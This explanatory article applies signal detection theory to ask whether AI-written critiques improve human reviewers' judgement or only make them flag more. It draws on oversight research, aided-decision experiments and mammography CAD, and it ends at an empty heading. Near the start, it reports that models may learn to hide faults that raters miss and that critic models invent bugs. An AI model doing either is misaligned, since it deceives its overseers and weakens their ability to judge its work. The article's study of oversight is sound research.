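# Do AI critiques help reviewers judge better, or only make them flag more?

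## How to tell better judgement from a greater readiness to flag

An AI critique is a language model's written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work, such as a bug in a program, a gap in a summary, or a false claim in an answer. AI developers have tried giving such critiques to the people who judge that work, and those people usually report more problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find faults in model-written summaries. People found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries when working alone, and in 78% when shown up to eight model-written critiques.

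That increase has two possible explanations. The critiques may have helped people see real faults they would have missed, or made them readier to object, so that they also marked down summaries with little wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that these figures did not let them tell fair criticism of weak answers from unfair criticism of good ones, and they went on to run a check with flaws that people had planted. To separate the two explanations, we need to know how often reviewers flagged sound work as well as flawed work, and have a way to combine the two rates. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, provides one.

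### What AI critiques are for

Much of the interest in critiques comes from the way companies train AI models. People compare or score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like those they rated highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can be no better than the ratings. If raters often overlook subtle bugs and reward the code that contains them, the model may learn to produce work that pleases raters but has the kinds of fault they tend to miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess models' output reliably. As a remedy, they trained CriticGPT to write critiques of code.

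The hope behind AI critiques is that checking an alleged bug is easier than finding one. A reviewer could then keep the real bugs and reject the rest, so the critic would not have to be right every time. But McAleese and colleagues warned that critics invent bugs, which can lead reviewers into mistakes they would not have made alone.

Researchers call the wider programme scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition of the problem as supervising systems that could outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. It found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Google DeepMind prefers the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also refer to the number of items that need checking. Its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives model-written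 critiques as an example of the help a human rater might receive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers use human judgements not only to train models directly but also to evaluate them and to train AI raters that do some of the rating in people's place.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that AI help is most welcome where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet human judgement is needed to establish that the help deserves trust. A critique that only makes raters stricter does not solve this problem. The raters will catch more bad answers, but they will also teach the model to avoid some good ones.

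### Two distributions and a cutoff

Suppose a reviewer has to pass or flag each answer in a set, where some answers contain a serious flaw and the rest are sound. Signal detection theory represents how suspicious each answer looks to the reviewer as a number on a scale. Some sound answers look suspicious because they are clumsy or take an odd route, and some flawed answers look fine. The theory therefore models the scores as two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for flawed answers further to the right. The reviewer chooses a cutoff and flags every answer that scores above it.

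A flawed answer above the cutoff is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A sound answer above the cutoff is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of flawed answers that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the reviewer flags. Together, these two rates summarize all four outcomes. If the reviewer lowers the cutoff, both rates go up. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to raise the hit rate and cut the false-alarm rate at the same time is to make the two curves overlap less.

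So the theory has two quantities where everyday talk of a "careful reviewer" has one. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell flawed from sound. The criterion, c, gives the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c belongs to a reviewer who flags readily, and a positive c to one who wants a good deal of evidence first. The formulas are

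d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. It is easy to see where the first formula comes from. Put the peak of the sound curve at zero. If the reviewer flags 16% of sound answers, the cutoff must lie one standard deviation above that peak, because 16% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. In general the cutoff lies at −z(false-alarm rate). By the same reasoning, the peak of the flawed curve lies z(hit rate) above the cutoff. Add the two distances and the result is d'. Subtract half of d' from the position of the cutoff and the result is c. (Some authors leave the minus sign out of c, Stanislaw and Todorov note, in which case negative values mean a reluctance to flag.)

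Psychologists usually call d' "sensitivity", but in medicine that word means the hit rate, while "specificity" means one minus the false-alarm rate. A radiologist can therefore correctly report that software raised sensitivity when a psychologist looking at the same data would find that sensitivity had not changed. This difference matters when reading the record of computer-aided detection in mammography, where software marks suspicious spots for the radiologist. "Discrimination" is a safer word for d'.

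Confusing the two quantities can also lead people to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually happens because their criterion for calling an item faulty drifts, not because they tire and can no longer see the faults. The remedies based on this explanation would have failed if the inspectors' eyesight had been the problem. Similarly, the definition of reasonable doubt in a judge's instructions affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

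### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a reviewer checks 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones. Without help, the reviewer flags 60 of the flawed answers and 20 of the sound ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, d', the difference between them, is about 1.10. With AI critiques, the reviewer flags 78 of the flawed answers. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Flawed answers flagged (of 100) | Sound answers flagged (of 100) | Accuracy | d' | c | AUC |
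|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| With critiques, case A | 78 | 37 | 70.5% | 1.10 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| With critiques, case B | 78 | 20 | 79% | 1.61 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

In both cases the reviewer catches 18 more flaws, so the two look equally successful if we consider only the flawed answers. In case A, the reviewer also raises 17 more false alarms. Discrimination is unchanged, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, and the share of flags that point at a real flaw falls from 75% to 68%. In case B, there are no extra false alarms, and that share rises to 80%.

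In Case A, a lower cutoff may be desirable when a missed flaw would be a disaster and a false alarm wastes five minutes. But telling the same reviewer to be stricter could lower the cutoff just as much, without AI.

A fall in c does not prove that a reviewer has merely become readier to flag. In case B, c falls from 0.29 to 0.03 even though the reviewer flags exactly as many sound answers as before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, and that midpoint moves to the right when the flawed curve does. To tell case A from case B, one has to look at d'.

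Comparing accuracy leads to the right conclusion in this example only because half of the answers are flawed. If the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same but only 100 answers in 1,000 are flawed, accuracy falls from 78% unaided to 64.5% in case A, and the critiques appear to do serious harm. If 900 in 1,000 are flawed, accuracy rises from 62% to 76.5%, and the critiques appear to help a great deal. The reviewer's ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones is the same throughout.

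The last column comes from the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. A reviewer who becomes stricter or more lenient without a change in d' moves along the same curve, as in case A, where the reviewer stays on the unaided curve. Reaching a higher curve, as in case B, requires better discrimination. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes its height and runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It is the chance that a reviewer shown one flawed and one sound answer side by side picks out the flawed one. In the simple model, the AUC equals Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns standard deviations back into proportions.

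*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experimental result close to case A. In word puzzles, 290 people decided whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People working alone were cautious, with an estimated criterion (c) of 1.16. A recommendation without an explanation lowered c by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, but neither d' nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion. A group given tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation had a criterion close to that of people working alone.

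This result may not apply directly to critiques. A "yes" meant that a theme was present, not that a piece of work was flawed, and the AI gave verdicts, whereas a critic gives reasons that a reviewer can check. Each person also solved only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, so the individual estimates of d' are rough and the study could have missed a modest gain. Still, an evaluation based on accuracy alone would have found no effect.

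### What the formulas assume

d' measures discrimination independently of the cutoff only if both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal standard deviations as particularly doubtful, and yes/no decisions alone are not enough to test either assumption. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection to memory research in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*. They argue that scores from yes/no tasks depend on what would have happened at other cutoffs, and therefore on the shape of distributions that nobody can observe.

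If the signal and noise curves differ in spread, d' changes with the cutoff even when discrimination stays the same. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives the example of an observer whose signal curve is 1.5 times as wide as the noise curve. The observer's true discrimination is 1.18, measured with d_a, a version of d' that divides the distance between the peaks by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. The ordinary formula gives 1.33 with a strict cutoff and 0.67 with a lenient one. A researcher who compared those two figures would conclude that the observer's discrimination had halved, although only the cutoff had changed.

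Across 11 sets of data on people detecting faint visual patterns and letters, Miyoshi and colleagues estimated that the signal curve was on average 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide as the noise curve, so this complication is not rare. The ratio may differ for flaws in essays or code, but suppose it held in case A. A reviewer who began at 60 hits and 20 false alarms, and only lowered the cutoff until false alarms reached 37, would get about 72 hits. The reviewer in case A has 78. On this assumption the critiques did help, raising d_a from 0.96 to 1.17, and the ordinary d' did not show the improvement. If the sound answers varied more than the flawed ones, d' would instead rise when a reviewer only lowered the cutoff, which would look like better judgement.

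Researchers cannot tell which of these situations holds from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. They can find out by collecting confidence ratings, which trace several points on the ROC curve, or they can avoid the cutoff by having reviewers choose between a flawed and a sound item. If a study records only yes/no decisions, a small change in d' alongside a large change in c is weak evidence either way.

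In a small study, a reviewer may flag every flawed item. The hit rate is then 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d' has no finite value. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before calculating the rates. With ten items of each kind, a perfect hit rate becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%, and the value of d' depends a good deal on the correction.

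### Automation bias and over-reliance

Signal detection theory describes the pattern of a reviewer's decisions. A second set of terms, from research on cockpits and clinics, describes how an automated aid produces that pattern. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines, also uses the term, applying it to people "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of an AI system.

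The bias shows up as two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer accepts a wrong flag, for instance by rejecting good code because of a bug the critic invented. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a real problem because the aid did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that studies of older, non-AI automation found both. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions with software that warns of dangerous ones. When the software failed to give a warning, they missed 28.7% more errors than participants who had no software.

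A reviewer of AI output who accepts a bug the critic invented in sound work adds a false alarm, and one who misses a real bug because the critic missed it loses a hit. Either mistake lowers d'. A critic whose errors are mostly invented bugs, with few missed ones, will also lower c, and the result can look much like case A.

In the narrower sense that Jain and colleagues measure, reviewers over-rely on an AI if they do worse with it than without it on the items it gets wrong. Measuring this requires an unaided comparison group, because people may find those items hard even without the AI. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect because it sorts items by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, and an AI that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found useful evidence.

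A reviewer can over-rely in this sense and still make better decisions overall, provided the AI is right often enough. A reviewer who copied every verdict of an AI with 78 hits and 20 false alarms would reproduce case B without judging anything. Here d' measures team discrimination, which scores the final decisions of the reviewer and the AI together, so a rise in d' does not show that the reviewer's own judgement has improved. For this reason, Recchia and colleagues want researchers to test whether an oversight method does better than deferring to the model.

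## What theory and laboratory tests say about a reviewer with an automated aid

A reviewer can gain from an aid's verdicts without copying them. Moving the cutoff on the right items can also raise d', even if the reviewer sees nothing new in the work.

Suppose an aid flags some answers as flawed and passes the rest without comment. Becoming readier to flag any answer would leave the reviewer's d' unchanged. But the reviewer might instead become readier to flag only the answers the aid flagged, and more reluctant to flag the rest. If the aid does better than chance, the reviewer then applies a low cutoff to most flawed answers and a high one to most sound answers, so the hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls.

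Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985. In their contingent criterion model, the reviewer sees the aid's verdict first, then chooses a cutoff that depends on it. According to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), this model has become the most common account of how people work with yes-or-no aids.

### The contingent criterion model step by step

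Suppose half of the answers are flawed and the reviewer's own d' is 1. The aid flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. Suppose also that the reviewer and the aid err independently, so the flaws the aid misses look just as suspicious to the reviewer as the flaws it catches. The same is true of the sound answers it flags and those it doesn't.

If an aid flags 80 of 100 flawed answers and 20 of 100 sound ones, the odds that an answer is flawed are 4 to 1 when the aid flags it and 1 to 4 when it doesn't.

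The reviewer's own impression also changes the odds that an answer is flawed. It multiplies them by e^(d'x), where x is the answer's position on the scale of suspicion, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. With a d' of 1, a flawed answer is about 2.7 times as likely as a sound one to fall one unit to the right of the midpoint.

If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the reviewer should flag an answer whenever the combined odds favour a flaw. After a flag from the aid, this means whenever 4 × e^x is greater than 1, which puts the cutoff at −ln 4, or −1.39. Where the aid has not flagged, the cutoff is +1.39. More generally,

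ideal cutoff = −ln(odds of a flaw, given the aid's verdict) / d'

where d' is the reviewer's own. *Online Supplement 1*, a technical appendix hosted by the American Psychological Association, gives the formulas for the remaining steps. With a cutoff of −1.39, the reviewer flags 97.0% of flawed answers and 81.2% of sound ones. With a cutoff of +1.39, the figures are 18.8% and 3.0%. The team's rates are averages of these, weighted by how often the aid flags each kind of answer:

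team hit rate = 0.8 × 0.970 + 0.2 × 0.188 = 0.814

team false-alarm rate = 0.2 × 0.812 + 0.8 × 0.030 = 0.186

Team discrimination is therefore about 1.78. The table compares this with other ways of using the same aid.

| Strategy | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 69.1% | 30.9% | 69.1% | 1.00 |
| Cutoff of −1.39 on every answer | 97.0% | 81.2% | 57.9% | 1.00 |
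| Aid alone | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 1.68 |
| Ideal shifts | 81.4% | 18.6% | 81.4% | 1.78 |
| Shifts half the ideal size | 79.2% | 20.8% | 79.2% | 1.62 |
| Cutoff of −1.39 after a flag, unchanged otherwise | 91.5% | 40.9% | 75.3% | 1.60 |

The reviewer's own ability to discriminate between answers is the same in every row that includes a reviewer. Under any of these strategies, the reviewer's d' is exactly 1 when measured separately among the answers the aid flagged and among those it passed. The team discriminates better only because the reviewer uses the aid's verdict to choose which cutoff to apply.

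In the bottom row, the reviewer flags more readily after the aid flags something but ignores the absence of a flag. A study of this reviewer would find that c fell from 0 to −0.57 and d' rose from 1.00 to 1.60. A large shift towards flagging and a large gain in discrimination can therefore have the same cause, so the question of which one "really" happened has no answer. Researchers can still ask whether the team's decisions improved, and whether the reviewer's own reading did.

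A reviewer who makes half-size shifts treats a flag as if it made the odds of a real flaw 2 to 1, when they are really 4 to 1. This caution makes the team slightly less accurate than the aid alone. The ideal reviewer dismisses about 6 of every 100 flags, about 4 of them correctly. The cautious reviewer dismisses about 18, and more than half of those point to real flaws.

### How much an aid can add

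Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best d' that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together, over a range of abilities. They found that a simple formula came close to the exact results:

best team d' ≈ √(d'H² + d'A² − 0.3 × d'H × d'A)

Here d'H is the human's discrimination and d'A is the aid's. The formula is an approximation that assumes the designer has set the aid's cutoff where it helps the team most. For the reviewer and aid in the example, it gives 1.82, slightly above the exact 1.78. Without the last term, it gives 1.96, the limit for an aid that passes on all its evidence. The difference is roughly what the team loses because the aid reports only a yes or a no.

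The benefit is largest when the human and the aid are about equally good. If both have a d' of 1, the team can reach at most about 1.3. If the same person works with an aid whose d' is 0.5, the limit is about 1.08. With an aid whose d' is 2, it is 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to the aid's performance.

These figures are upper limits, and a team whose members differ widely in ability can easily do worse than its better member alone. A person who gives a poor aid too much weight may do worse than with no aid, and one who gives a good aid too little weight makes the team do worse than the aid would alone. Meyer and Kuchar found that when the two abilities are far apart, the team benefits only if the person's trust in the aid falls within a narrow range. Reviewers working with an AI critic that greatly outperforms them would therefore have little chance to improve on its accuracy and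 could easily reduce it.

The ceilings also assume that the reviewer and the aid err independently. Meyer and Kuchar note that in practice people and aids often work from related information, which lowers the possible benefit. If a critic misses the same subtle bugs that reviewers miss, the lack of a critique will reinforce their mistaken belief that the code is correct.

However, the model treats the reviewer's d' as fixed, and an alert may make people look harder. In one experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, the data suggested that people were on a different ROC curve when an alert was present, perhaps because they examined the evidence more carefully. An aid with this effect would improve the reviewer's own reading of the evidence as well as the team's decisions.

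### What a critique adds to a flag

The contingent criterion model covers aids that only give a verdict. A written critique usually also says where the alleged flaw is and why it is a flaw. This extra content matters most when the verdict carries little information.

The ideal shift after a flag depends on how much more often the aid flags flawed items than sound ones. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, an aid with a d' of 1 flags readily, catching 79% of signals but also flagging 42% of items that contain no signal. The user, whose d' is also 1, should lower the cutoff by 0.63 after an alarm but raise it by 1.01 after silence, because silence from such an aid is stronger evidence than an alarm.

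A critic that objects to everything flags 100% of flawed answers and 100% of sound ones, so its objection doesn't change the odds that an answer is flawed. The ideal shift in the reviewer's cutoff is therefore zero. A reviewer who flags more readily because such a critic has objected is lowering the cutoff on every answer, which leaves discrimination (d') unchanged. Any gain in discrimination has to come from the content of the objections, such as where they point, how serious they are and whether they hold up when checked.

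People find it hard to ignore uninformative warnings. Meyer and Kuchar describe experiments on a simulated production task in which some participants saw warning lights unrelated to the state of the system and kept responding to them. With a critic that always objects, this habit changes only c, but with one that objects at random to half of the answers, it lowers d'. If the reviewer in the example treated such objections as making the odds 2 to 1, and silence as making them 1 to 2, d' would fall from 1.00 to 0.79.

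Pointing to a location can help a reviewer even if the objection itself is no evidence of a bug. Suppose a program consists of 16 functions, at most one of which has a bug, and a reviewer judging any single function has a d' of 2. The reviewer judges the whole program by the function that looks worst. With 16 functions, there is a fair chance that a sound one will look bad, so the reviewer must set a high cutoff to avoid frequent false alarms. If the reviewer limits false alarms to 20% of sound programs, they catch only 53% of the buggy ones.

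If this reviewer had a critic that objected to every program but always named the right function when there was a bug, the reviewer would have to examine only one function per program. They would then catch 88% of the buggy programs, with the same 20% false alarm rate. But if the critic named the right function only half the time, a reviewer who examined only the named function would catch 54%, almost the same as with no critic.

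In a similarly structured experiment from 1977, which Meyer and Kuchar summarize, participants looked for a longer line among 16 lines arranged in four groups. Some cues indicated only that a longer line might be present, while others indicated which group it was supposedly in. Participants responded to both kinds of cue but benefited only from those that gave a location. However, Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites earlier findings that marks on mammograms help people's search when they are correct and hinder it when they are wrong.

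Psychologists have disagreed about whether a location cue sharpens perception or only changes how people use what they perceive. In *Enhancement of perceptual sensitivity*, Bashinski and Bacharach (1980) directed people's attention to the left or right before a faint signal might appear. They reported that the cue improved discrimination and had no discernible effect on the decision process. *Visual Attention Modulates Signal Detectability* (1990) recounts Müller and Findlay's 1987 objection that the method of calculating d', the measure of discrimination, favoured the cued side. It adds that, under certain assumptions, people could raise their measured discrimination just by giving more weight to evidence from the cued place.

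A critique that gives a reason can help the reviewer more than one that only marks a location. If a critic claims that a function crashes on an empty list, the reviewer can run it on an empty list and get evidence that a first reading or a bare flag would not have supplied. That evidence moves the two curves further apart, as long as the check usually exposes an invented bug. If the reviewer cannot run the check, a plausible but false reason makes a sound answer look more suspicious, and d' may fall.

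*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper posted online in 2013, argues that weighing an aid's advice is counterproductive unless the user can tell when the aid, or the user working alone, is likely to be wrong. A user who can't tell would do better to routinely accept the advice or routinely ignore it. Even when an aid helps, the benefit may come from the information it displays rather than its recommendations. The contingent criterion model gives more reason for hope because it gives the user some of this ability. A reviewer who overrules a flag only when an answer looks very sound is overruling the flags most likely to be wrong.

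### Seven models of teamwork, and what people did

Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to ideal use of a good aid. Participants saw images made of blue and orange dots and had to decide which colour was more common. The split was close, as each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. In some blocks of trials, an aid with a d' of 3 gave its answer before the image appeared. Participants knew from the instructions that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could disagree with it. After every image, they found out whether their own answer was correct.

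The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants. The aid gave a colour in all three, and in the first and third it also gave a number that was higher when its evidence was stronger. In the third, participants also earned five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

The aid made participants more accurate. If orange is counted as the signal, participants in the first experiment had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14% working alone, and 90% and 10% with the aid. Across all three experiments, sensitivity (d') rose by an average of 0.54. But aided participants were right only about 90% of the time, and could have reached 93% by copying the aid without looking at the images.

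To see how much of the aid's potential benefit participants had missed, Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' aided d' with the predictions of seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. A positive figure in the table means the model predicted better performance than the participants achieved.

| Model | How the person and the aid reach a decision | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
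|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the strength of their evidence, giving the better judge more weight | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Average the strength of their evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | The person shifts the cutoff by the right amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "no" only if both judge "no" | +0.46 |
| Best decides | The better judge decides every case | +0.29 |
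| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | In a disagreement, choose at random | −0.27 |

Participants performed between the levels predicted by the two least efficient models. Probability matching came closest to their performance, but they were probably not using that strategy, because their answers leaned towards the aid's verdict much less than it predicts. Participants who saw numbers showing the strength of the evidence did not improve detectably more than those who did not, and the scoring system did not clearly help.

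Bartlett and McCarley then estimated the cutoffs participants used. The cutoffs averaged −0.54 after a "yes" from the aid and 0.60 after a "no", while the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. Participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, much like the cautious reviewer in the worked example. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after a measure of the cutoff, and Meyer and Kuchar list similar findings from industrial inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection.

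Another account fitted the data equally well. In it, people make up their own minds and, when the aid disagrees, defer to it on some fraction of occasions, however sure they are, rather than shifting a cutoff. To fit the results, this fraction had to vary across participants over almost the whole range from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought such complete inconsistency implausible and tentatively preferred sluggish shifts. If people shift their cutoffs sluggishly, strong evidence against the aid makes them more likely to overrule it, whereas if they simply defer, the strength of their evidence makes no difference and they waste some of what they know.

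*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) followed this up with two experiments in which people judged numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The model that best fitted the data was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their cutoff too little and sometimes defer to the aid. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, telling them to trust the critic more would address only part of the problem.

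### Better aids, wasted more

People perform no better on more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage with the help of a 93% reliable aid. Their results came closest to the least efficient of the models compared, in which the person defers to the aid half the time. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help them judge whether two faces matched. They consistently did worse than the system alone, and their results again came closest to the least efficient models.

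People fall further short of making ideal use of an aid as the aid becomes more reliable. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved discrimination, but the weakest did not. People still made nearly ideal use of the weakest aid, because they rightly gave it little weight, and they used the more reliable aids much less efficiently.

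*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task among 127 participants. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In the formula for the ideal cutoff, a more reliable aid changes the odds more, and a harder task lowers the person's own d'. Both require a larger shift in the cutoff, which may explain why people who shift too little miss the ideal by more in these conditions. AI developers also most want critiques to work when tasks are hard and aids are strong.

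*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people, so this underuse does not seem to be a general inability to combine opinions. It also occurs in tasks that don't involve dots or luggage. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found in ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and deepfake detection, that when people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time.

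Most of these experiments gave participants no way to check the aid's answer except by looking at the stimulus again. A written critique gives reviewers more to check, so the results may understate how much critiques help. They do suggest that even an accurate verdict from a critic, given without an explanation, will help reviewers much less than it could in theory.

### Telling people how sure the aid is

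One possible remedy is for the aid to show when it is likely to be right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people which of four colours was most common among moving dots. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and could then change their answers. Four versions of the AI were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' final accuracy was 67% when the ratings carried no information and 78% when they separated right from wrong almost perfectly.

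A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but had equally informative confidence ratings, and its users also reached 78%. They did better than people whose AI was more accurate but less informative about its own errors. This implies that having a critic mark doubtful objections as doubtful may be worth some loss of accuracy.

Even here, people did not get the full benefit of the AI. Participants with the most informative 66% AI were right 53% of the time on their own. If they had followed the AI whenever it was confident and kept their own answers otherwise, their expected final accuracy would have been about 84%, assuming the AI's errors did not fall on images that were especially hard for them.

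It is not clear why these participants used the confidence ratings when Bartlett and McCarley's participants ignored similar information. A rating out of 100 is easier to interpret than a label such as "Orange 2.14", and answering first may have made people compare the AI's confidence with their own.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), a study of simulated subway security, suggests the opposite. Students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained one. An automated aid drew a red rectangle around anything it detected and displayed a message. The binary alarm displayed either "Danger" or "Safe", while the likelihood alarm could also display two less certain messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe". Each student used both alarms, at a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%.

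With the binary alarm, participants' d' rose with the aid's reliability and exceeded the aid's own d' at every level, by about 70%, 41% and 11%. With the likelihood alarm, participants' d' peaked at 80% reliability and dropped to 1.87 at 90%, well below the aid's own 2.56. Zhou suggests that less certain messages help when an aid is often wrong, because they make people look more carefully, but cause confusion when people could simply follow the aid.

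That conclusion rests on only 18 students, six at each level of reliability, so one or two confused participants could have produced the drop. At 90% reliability, the two extra messages appeared on only about 16 of every 100 images, so such a large effect is surprising. Zhou also excluded one person for scoring below the aid, which is one of the outcomes the experiment was meant to measure.

The study also had no condition without an aid, so it cannot show whether the alarms improved people's performance. Zhou estimates that most participants would have had a d' of about 2 on their own. The weakest aid had a d' of 1.05, and the team's 70% gain over it brought the team to only about 1.8. If Zhou's estimate is right, the students might have done better without that aid.

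## What happened when clinics adopted computer-aided detection

The largest record of experts working with an aid that points out possible problems comes from mammography. American radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD) on breast X-rays after 1998, and researchers linked their readings to cancer registries. Calling a woman back for more tests, known as a recall, is the equivalent of a flag. A recall is a hit if she has cancer and a false alarm if she doesn't.

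### A second look, prompted by marks

CAD software marks patterns on a mammogram that resemble tumours or clusters of tiny calcium deposits. The radiologist is supposed to read the mammogram without the marks first, then decide whether any of the marks justifies a recall. US rules require this order, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, and radiologists must not drop a finding of their own because the software left it unmarked. A radiologist who follows both rules can only add recalls, so the marks can raise the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but can't lower either. They improve discrimination only if the radiologist chooses the extra recalls well.

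Nearly all the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD) are wrong. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which the radiologist rejected 97.4% of them. Constance Lehman, then a radiologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues calculated that, on the most optimistic view of CAD, the software would help radiologists find one extra cancer and would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every 1,000 women screened.

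In the test described in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer. A mark's location is useful, but its mere presence is therefore very weak evidence of cancer, much like an objection from a critic that objects to almost everything.

### Approval and payment

The first approved system was R2 Technology's M1000 ImageChecker. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory panel backed it unanimously. According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, FDA medical officer William Sacks told the panel that the system could pick out 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review. The FDA approved it on June 26, 1998, and announced three days later that it could reduce the number of women whose diagnosis is delayed by a missed abnormality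 (FDA, 1998).

The evidence came from studies on selected mammograms. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that the device raised radiologists' detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* summarizes a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have cut those misses by 77%. Radiologists would then have detected about 95% of cancers, but only if they had picked out every correct mark from the false ones and acted on it.

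A radiologist who finds 80% of cancers and recalls 10% of healthy women could also find 88% just by lowering the cutoff for recall until the false-alarm rate reached 17%. Something similar happened in the test with the 82% figure, where 19 radiologists read a set of difficult cases. With CAD, their hit rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% and their false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 23.9%. Their discrimination (d') barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51, while their cutoff (criterion c) fell from 0.71 to 0.45.

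Few clinics bought the software at first, even though it had been approved. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* puts early adoption at under 5% and attributes the later surge to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, which agreed to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

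*CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) quotes the biostatistician Donald Berry, who gave other reasons for CAD's popularity, none of which depends on it improving anyone's judgement. Manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography machines, Medicare paid $16.50 per use in 2008, and the marks, or their absence, could help a radiologist defend against a malpractice suit. Berry also thought radiologists found the marks comforting, perhaps wrongly.

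### The same radiologist before and after seeing the marks

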